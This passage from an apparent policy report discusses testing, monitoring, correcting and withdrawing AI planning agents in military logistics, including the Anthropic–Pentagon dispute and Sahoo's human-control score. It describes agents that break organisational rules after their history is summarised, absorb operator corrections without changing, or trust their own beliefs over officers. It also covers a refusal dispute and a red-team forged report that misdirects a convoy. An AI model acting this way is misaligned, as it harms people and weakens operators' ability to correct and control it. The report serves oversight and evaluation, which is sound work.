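Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about the same question. The company supplied Claude for classified work, but its contract terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said it excluded autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough to run them without human control. The Pentagon answered that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use its tools within the law, and that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes".

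The two sides describe the restrictions differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two prohibitions the court described. The narrower version would permit a fuel-planning agent, but Michael's might forbid it.

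Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" term by the 27th, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. US forces still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

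Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws to make it. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under the first law, finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the second covers "any person".

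Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found reasonable the government's concern that a refusal by Claude during an operation could cost lives. The government had produced evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

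One side therefore worries that the model will act wrongly and the other that it will not act, and both are reliability problems that testers can measure. The brigade could submit 300 lawful supply requests that mention ammunition, casualties and enemy positions, and count the refusals. A contract that permits any lawful use does not guarantee a low refusal rate or a low error rate. Kane and Chaudhry dislike leaving such policy to a private company, but they think the Pentagon's own weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge.

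On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

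Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In November he said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work, which does not rule out other uses.

For a tester, replacing the model inside Maven creates a new configuration of a system that had just been used in a war. Michael said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster". These impressions are useful, but he gave no error rates for the old model or the new ones. He also said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the brigade should probably agree. A second model that has already passed the same tests would let it change supplier without starting again.

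### Britain, NATO, Ukraine and China

Britain's approach is the closest to the assurance case. Its defence safety standard has long required an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers the whole department and makes named senior officers responsible for it. The brigade's file would fit this system well. A British commander would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claims, which is the problem that worries Richard and colleagues. There is also little public evidence of how the rules work on a general-purpose agent.

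NATO leaves most approvals to its members. The alliance adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, and in 2024 it called for a shared network of test facilities. It also acquired Maven quickly, in about six months. Although members share the principles, one member's approval doesn't automatically count for another. If the American brigade wanted its agent to read a Polish unit's fuel reports, Poland could reasonably ask for the test results or run its own tests.

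Since July 2025, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology group, Brave1, has invited foreign companies to send products for trials at the front, and Ukrainian users report on how they perform. These trials are more realistic than any exercise. If a drone can't cope with Russian jamming, the failure is obvious, but a planning agent's errors are much harder to see. Ukraine also accepts risks that a country at peace need not take, because its alternative is often to fight with nothing.

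Little is publicly known about how China approves military AI. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open Llama model to answer military questions, calling the tool ChatBIT. The researchers said it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether the tool was in service. The June memorandum says America's competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight, but the published text gives no evidence. Chinese forces may be fielding agents faster than American forces, or they may be having the same trouble making them work.

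### Weapons reviews and the UN talks

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A weapons review differs from the legal review of an individual strike. American targeting doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry summarise it, requires positive identification, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

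The hypothetical brigade agent, which proposes moves and supplies but no attacks, almost certainly falls outside Article 36. Lawyers disagree about whether an agent that nominates targets is a means or method of warfare, because it fires nothing but may change how a force chooses what to fire at. A cautious government would review such an agent anyway. The brigade should at least treat any proposal to add targets to the envelope as a new system that needs a new legal review.

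On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The talks have focused on weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. A planning agent that sends its proposals to an officer would therefore probably fall outside the new rules, even if the officer had only seconds to consider each one.

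### The decision on the brigade agent

The fielding authority has four options for the invented agent. Under all four, an officer still approves every proposal, as the mission envelope requires.

| Option | What changes in the brigade | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nothing, and the staff plan by hand | The staff do worse with the agent, or nobody has tested the field version |
| Advice only | The staff make their own plan, then compare it with the agent's | Good bench results and no broken prohibitions, with the theatre still uncertain |
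| Field in stages | The agent takes over one kind of task at a time | Acceptable error and catch rates for the first task, and a working fallback |
| Field fully | The agent covers the whole envelope, and the staff stop planning in parallel | All thresholds met in an operational test with an adaptive enemy, heat, lost links and the busiest hours |

Suppose the file contains the following results. In 300 cases, the agent made no proposals that contradicted the brigade's own reports. In an exercise, companies ran short of fuel six times with the agent and ten times without it. But on a hot computer each proposal took 17 minutes, two more than the limit. Officers caught 45 of 48 planted errors in quiet hours but only three of 12 in the busiest hours. The red team used a captured terminal to forge an entry in the road log, which led to one convoy being sent towards a mined bridge.

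These results rule out full fielding. Rejection would be excessive because the agent seems to help, although the difference between six shortages and ten in one exercise could easily be luck. Using the agent only for advice is safer but creates more work than it appears to, because the staff have to do the planning twice. In a busy week they would be tempted to skip their own plan, which would amount to full fielding without a decision by the brigade.

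The remaining option is to field the agent in stages. The first stage could cover only rations and spare parts, about 60 proposals a day, with the agent limited to 20 an hour and running on a better-cooled computer. If 14% of proposals were wrong and officers caught errors at the rate they did in quiet hours, they would miss about one bad proposal every two days. Most of these would cause a late or misdirected delivery. The second stage would add fuel, and the third would add proposals to move companies of troops.

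The Pentagon already approves some equipment this way. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an announcement carried by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memorandum on counter-drone systems that calls for interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk. Under the memorandum, the services don't have to repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy. The same approach would be good for agents, but the brigade would have to define "material change" to include a new model, tool or data source, and perhaps a month's growth in the agent's memory.

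Thirty days of the first stage would produce 1,800 proposals. If none led to a severe failure and all were independent, the upper bound on the severe failure rate would be about 1 in 600. But the 60 proposals made each day would share the same reports and weather. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 1,800 would count as only about 141 independent trials, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%. The proposals would also be evidence only about rations, so the testers need a fresh exercise with an opposing force before the agent moves companies. What they learn in the first stage about officers' habits and the equipment may carry over.

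Each approval should expire on a fixed date, so that use of the agent ends unless someone decides to continue it. The 30-day rule for new models complicates this. If the brigade installed each new model as soon as it arrived and restarted the stage each time, the agent might never get past rations. If the brigade did not restart the stage, it would move a new model to the next stage based on an older model's record. The brigade would do better to keep the tested model for the whole stage and run the new one beside it on the same requests, without showing officers the new model's proposals, until the results justify a change.

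## Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing the agent

The brigade's approval covers the hypothetical agent that its testers examined. Once that agent starts planning rations and spare parts, it begins to differ from the version they tested, even if nobody installs an update. Officers need ways to notice changes, find their causes and correct them, and they must be able to manage without the agent.

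### Why test results go out of date

The agent's surroundings change. If the engineers who updated the road log every hour hand the job to a company that updates it once a day, the agent's routes will get worse even though its software is the same. The enemy also learns. If a forged report makes a convoy turn round, an enemy scout can see that it worked, and the enemy will send more like it.

The agent's memory grows too, and even harmless notes can affect its work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as a dislike of waiting, and then set them unrelated professional tasks. The models often chose worse settings for their tools, such as a quick check instead of a thorough one. Depending on the model, 38% to 83% of the settings that mattered got worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral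 memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to produce the largest effect, so these figures are worst cases. In the brigade, a note that the colonel hates long briefings might lead the agent to check fewer road reports.

An agent can also lose its rules during a long task. When its history grows too long for the model to read, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which can leave the rules out. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to break those rules. With the full history in view, no model did. After the software summarized the history, the same models broke rules in 30% of runs with the same requests.

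Violations of rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 percentage points, compared with six for general norms such as not reading secret keys. A brigade's temporary ban on touching the medical unit's fuel is the more vulnerable kind of rule. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones lost fewer rules. Violations returned to zero with a simple remedy, in which the software reinserted the exact rule after every summary.

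Ordinary version control would miss all these changes. Richard and colleagues found no established way to set a new baseline for a system whose behaviour has changed while its version stayed the same.

### Telling a real change from normal variation

An agent's results vary from run to run, so one bad day may be due to chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) points out that without a measure of this ordinary variation, nobody can tell whether an intervention worked or the results changed by chance. Testers can measure the variation by running the same tasks many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory.

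The brigade also needs a baseline from real work. Suppose officers reject an average of 12 of the agent's 60 daily proposals, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day spread) of three. A control chart raises an alarm when the daily number of rejections falls outside a band around the average. The table compares two band widths, assuming the counts follow a bell curve and each day is independent.

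| Band | Alarm when rejections are | False alarms | Average wait to detect a rise from 12 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | Below 6 or above 18 | One every 22 days | 2 days |
| Three standard deviations | Below 3 or above 21 | One a year | 6 days |

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. The agent would make 360 proposals in six days, so the brigade should probably accept the extra false alarms. An alarm can also result from stricter officers rather than a worse agent, which is one reason to keep having a second officer grade a random sample.

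Deciding whether the baseline should move is harder. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned from each other as some of the facts changed. A band fixed at the start raised repeated alarms about this legitimate learning, but a band recalculated from the previous 200 steps did not. The researchers then had one agent begin replacing its answers with a meaningless phrase, up to 75% of the time. The moving band detected this change when it took 10 steps. When it was spread over 800 steps, the band shifted along with it and mostly missed it, while the other agents became less accurate.

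The same could happen in the brigade if daily rejections rose by half a proposal a week. They would go from 12 to 18 in 12 weeks, but the daily average would never be more than about half a rejection above the previous fortnight's. Helm and colleagues suspect that this trade-off applies to every monitor. Richard and colleagues recommend using a moving baseline to detect sudden changes together with a fixed reference to detect slow ones.

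One such reference is a frozen copy of the approved agent, with its original model, settings and starting memory. The brigade would regularly give the frozen copy and the fielded agent the same live requests and measure how often they choose differently. *RADE* (2026) has a formula for comparing successive versions of a system that also suits this purpose:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the two versions' choices on request x, such as whether to propose a delivery or refer the request to an officer. Suppose the fielded agent and the frozen copy differ on 21 of 100 requests, while two runs of the frozen copy differ on eight. The memory then probably explains some of the other 13 differences.

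An officer still has to look at the 21 cases, because the fielded agent may have learned something useful, such as which depot always delivers late. The formula also counts only the type of choice. If both versions propose a delivery but one sends it over a mined bridge, D does not change, so someone has to grade the contents of the proposals as well. The brigade can use a frozen copy only while it can still run the old model, which a vendor may retire.

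### Finding the cause

Suppose the fielded agent has started proposing to send one company half the spare parts it asks for. The event log should list every source, note and tool the agent used, and when it used them. Comparing the log with one from before the change might show that the agent now reads a note about waste before each of these proposals. The note may have caused the change, but the log can't prove that it did.

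Engineers can test the suspicion by replaying the request. The brigade's software saves every answer that the agent's tools return, so the replay can use the same answers even if the real depot has since changed. The engineers run the request 20 times with the full memory and get 16 half-sized deliveries. They get two with an empty memory and three when they remove only the note about waste, so the note is almost certainly the cause. Dabas and colleagues also used neutral memories as a control, because having any notes in memory can change a model's choices. The engineers could do the same by replacing the note with an equally long one about the weather.

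A replay reproduces only what the software recorded. If an officer told the agent something by voice and nobody logged it, the engineers will replay a different situation from the one the agent faced. Richard and colleagues add that developers rarely record the source of each memory item, and that they have to do so when the agent writes the item.

Even when the cause is proven, someone who knows the commander's intent has to decide whether the change was wrong. The agent may be following the commander's order to the staff to save spare parts. Or that order may have expired last week, and the agent is drifting from its goal, as agents did in the experiments described earlier.

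### Making a correction reach every copy

Deleting a false note is easy, but the agent may already have used it in summaries, saved plans and messages to other agents. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting, correcting or replacing a source. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of the agents' later actions still used invalidated information.

Their own method first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, then rebuilds what still has good support and checks it before the agent may use it again. This cut the use of invalidated information to zero, but the method guarantees that result only if the software has a complete record of what the agent derived from what. It also restored only 5% to 45% of the candidates for repair, depending on the benchmark and the type of change. Officers should therefore expect an agent to have less information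 to use after a correction.

Permanently withdrawing every conclusion that relied on bad information would discard some sound ones. If the agent used a forged report and an engineer's inspection to conclude that a road was clear, the inspection still supports that conclusion. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a check for such independent support.

An agent's actions are harder to undo than errors in its notes. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that cancels false beliefs, quarantines summaries based on them and reverses tool actions where possible. If an action is irreversible, the system can only log it. In the brigade, an officer can withdraw a proposal from the list with a click, but has to radio a truck that has already left, and may be too late.

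The correction also has to arrive in time. Suppose the agent eventually makes 200 proposals a day, a quarter of them from a copy at a forward post. The staff discover a forged report at 10:00, but the forward post is offline until 14:00. In those four hours its copy will make about eight proposals, any of which may depend on the forged report. The brigade could require every copy and sub-agent to confirm each correction, and have an officer radio the crew of any copy that doesn't. If the radio fails too, the copy should stop using that kind of report once its last confirmation is more than an hour old.

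### Sahoo's control score

Sahoo, whose scenario of eight drones at a river crossing appeared earlier, proposes measuring continuously how much control people have over their agents. The framework covers six ways of losing control:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the framework measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the officer who gave it | Match between intended and actual meaning |
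| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Effect of corrections |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | Gap between their beliefs |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small actions add up to something nobody can undo | Remaining budget for irreversible actions |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | Time since the last confirmed update |
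| Cascade severance | One compromised agent makes others defensive until people lose control of the group | Share of agents that respond and follow orders |

Three of the measures have simple formulas.

- **Correction effect** = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change. A drone that should move all its sensor time away from a target but moves 40% scores 0.4.
- **Belief divergence** = the largest gap, across all the important assessments, between the agent's confidence and the operator's. If the agent is 90% sure of a target and the operator 50%, the gap is 0.4.
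- **Irreversibility used** = the sum of the scores of all actions so far, from 0 for an action that is easy to undo to 1 for one that is impossible to undo. When the total reaches the commander's budget, the agent must stop and ask.

The framework converts each measure to a scale on which 1 means full control, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

control score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

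The agent operates normally when the score is above 0.8. As the score falls, the agent is checked more, then limited to reversible actions, then limited to self-preservation and holding position. Below 0.2, it goes to a preset safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent's reasoning can't override them.

In the scenario, the score moves as follows:

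| Minute | Event | Score | Lowest measure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Correction effect | Normal operations |
| 23 | Three drones believe false sensor data about a target | 0.64 | Belief gap | More frequent updates, and a small test order to the three drones |
| 28 | The commander tells all the drones to ignore the target, and one only partly complies | 0.58 | Belief gap | Reversible actions only, with irreversibility budgets frozen |
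| 33 | The commander resets the drone's beliefs about the target, and an audit flags the false feed | 0.71 | Irreversibility budget | Some restrictions lifted |
| 45 | The commander confirms the state of every drone | 0.86 | Not stated | Normal operations |

The invented scenario illustrates the framework but doesn't test it, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need to be calibrated against real agents. Nobody has shown that a score of 0.58 is more dangerous than one of 0.64, or that 0.6 is the right limit.

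Some of the scenario's numbers don't fit the formulas. At the start, the correction measure is the raw ratio, 0.92. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, apparently because it is divided by a target of 0.6. Using the raw ratio throughout would have given a control score of 0.40, at the threshold for a much stricter response. The share of drones under control stays at 100% although one of the eight is disobeying. The irreversibility measure must have risen from 0.71 to at least 0.86 by the end, although a running total of irreversible actions can't fall. The commander may have enlarged the budget for such actions, but the scenario doesn't mention it.

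Using the lowest of the six measures as the score also makes false alarms more common. If each measure dipped by mistake 2% of the time, independently, the score would do so about 11% of the time. But an average would be worse. If five measures were at 1 and one was at 0.1, the average would be 0.85, which counts as normal even if the agent was ignoring every correction.

Several measures need a working link. An operator can't confirm an update or compare beliefs with a drone that is out of contact, so the score falls over time. An enemy with a jammer could use this to force the drones into a safe state. Sahoo anticipates such attacks and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random. That would make them harder to exploit, but a long enough outage would still lower the score. A commander who expects jamming could allow a longer gap between updates, and the drone's own computer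 could track its irreversible actions.

A more basic objection is that the framework's belief measure can penalise an agent for being right. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a bridge is mined, and the officer puts the chance at 10%. If the maximum gap is 1, as the scenario's numbers imply, the measure falls to 0.2 and the agent loses nearly all its freedom to act, even if the bridge is mined.

In reply, Sahoo gives the human authority by default and relies on higher-level monitoring to detect a compromised operator. The agent must also flag the disagreement and present its evidence. The score measures control rather than accuracy, and an agent that overrode officers whenever it was confident would be dangerous even if it were usually right. But an officer can be mistaken without being compromised. The framework would work better if the evidence also went to a second officer whenever the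 gap was large, which might save the convoy.

The brigade could adopt parts of the framework without using its overall score. Its staff could occasionally issue a small, harmless correction, such as holding back ten crates at a depot, and check whether the agent's next proposals allow for it. They probably should not ask officers to state their confidence in every assessment, because that would leave less time for checking proposals.

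### When evidence should expire

Different kinds of evidence go out of date at different speeds. The results of a heat test stay valid until someone changes the computer or its case, or the climate gets hotter. The officers' catch rate is out of date once half of them rotate home, even if the agent hasn't changed. The brigade's file should therefore give every result its own expiry date and name the person who must renew it.

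Some events should end the evidence's validity early:

| Event | What the brigade does at once | What it tests again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Keeps the old model in use and runs the new one beside it | Nearly everything, including prohibitions and stored attacks |
| New tool or data source | Blocks the connection | Tasks that use it, permissions and hidden instructions |
| New region | Uses the agent for advice only | Local roads, maps and reports, and the expected mix of conditions |
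| Suspected deception | Pauses proposals that rely on the suspect source and saves the memory | The agent and its officers against the new deception |

The response to suspected deception is deliberately narrow, because if every suspicious message shut down the whole agent for a month of tests, the enemy could disable it at any time by sending a crude forgery.

When an agent's behaviour changes gradually, there is no obvious point at which to retest it, roll it back or retire it. Richard and colleagues call this threshold a primary unresolved issue. The brigade can choose a number, such as a 10-point rise in disagreement with the frozen copy, but that would be a judgement unsupported by published research.

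### Withdrawing an agent that the staff depend on

The largest public example of a withdrawal is the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026. The Pentagon removed it because of the dispute over terms, not a failure in service, but the case shows how hard it is to remove a model once people rely on it.

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions from the March order to remove the technology within 180 days. Exemptions were for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and each request had to include a plan for reducing the risk.

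Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from that month, says some staff then went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers faced losing agents they had built to sift data, and some staff delayed the change or prepared to switch back if the dispute ended. Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the order allowed.

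Sources disagree about when the department finished removing Anthropic's products. In October it announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But several people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. These people may have known of uses that senior officials did not know about, and that lack of knowledge would make it harder to withdraw a faulty model.

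A brigade that discovers a dangerous fault can't wait six months, so it needs a way to stop the agent within minutes and work without it until the replacement arrives. To stop the agent, an officer blocks new proposals, freezes those already on the list, and checks every accepted proposal that units haven't yet carried out. Engineers save the agent's memory and logs before anyone deletes anything. The staff then rebuild their picture of the situation from the supply ledger and unit reports, because the agent's summaries may repeat its errors.

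A brigade that withdraws its agent needs enough staff to do the work by hand. Suppose each decision takes an officer 12 minutes. The 60 daily decisions on rations and spare parts would take 12 hours, or one officer's shift. If the agent later makes all 200 daily proposals, replacing it would take 40 hours of work a day. A brigade that had meanwhile cut its planning staff to two officers on 12-hour shifts could handle only 120 decisions a day. It would need a list of what to plan first, probably medical supplies, ammunition and fuel, and a source of extra planners. Staff also lose skills they don't practise, so they should regularly plan a shift by hand while the agent is working well.

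A second approved model would shorten the time the brigade is without an agent, but it may have the same fault if the cause is a poisoned note in the agent's memory or a bad data source. The brigade should find the cause before it gives the old memory to a new model.

### Incident records

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and how often it happens. For each incident, the brigade should save the agent's exact configuration and memory, the reports it read, its proposal, the officer's decision and how long it took, and any harm. The record should include near misses, such as a convoy that an alert driver stopped before a mined bridge. It should also count similar proposals that went well, because five bad routes out of 50 call for a different response from five out of 5,000.

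Under Sahoo's framework, any control score below 0.6 would lead to a review of the causes, who was responsible and which rules need to change. Sahoo also proposes incident reporting like that in aviation. Technical details would remain classified, but civilian overseers would learn that an incident had occurred, who was accountable and what had been corrected. Keeping the details classified partly answers the objection that incident reports would teach an enemy how to attack. Even a bare count of incidents could reveal something, though, so the military might have to delay publication.

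Public records of military AI contain little of this. Unnamed sources revealed the report that almost led to the boarding of a Chinese ship, and the Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the Minab strike. Accounts of Maven's use in Iran give the number of targets but not how many were wrong. Army Cyber Command said that no agent had strayed, but it did not define straying or give the number of tasks. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's report on its July exercise listed the number of runs, the models and each unsanctioned action, so outside researchers could investigate the causes. Militaries should be able to publish similar detail about at least some unclassified agents.

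### A schedule for the brigade agent

For the 30 days in which the invented agent plans only rations and spare parts, a workable schedule might be:

| When | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift | Every copy confirms the current rules and corrections | Pause that copy |
| Every night | The agent runs 20 stored cases, using a duplicate of its memory | Replay the failures and look for the cause |
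| Every week | The frozen copy and the fielded agent answer the same 100 live requests, and an officer grades the differences | Pause the affected kind of proposal |
| Every two weeks | The staff plan one shift by hand | Add planners or give the agent less to do |
| Day 30 | The fielding authority reviews all results and incidents | The approval lapses |

The duplicate memory prevents notes from the stored cases from affecting real work. At about 11 minutes per proposal, 20 cases take just under four hours on the field computer. A hundred would take more than 18 hours. The computer already needs 11 hours for the day's 60 real proposals, so the weekly comparison has to run on an identical computer at a rear headquarters.
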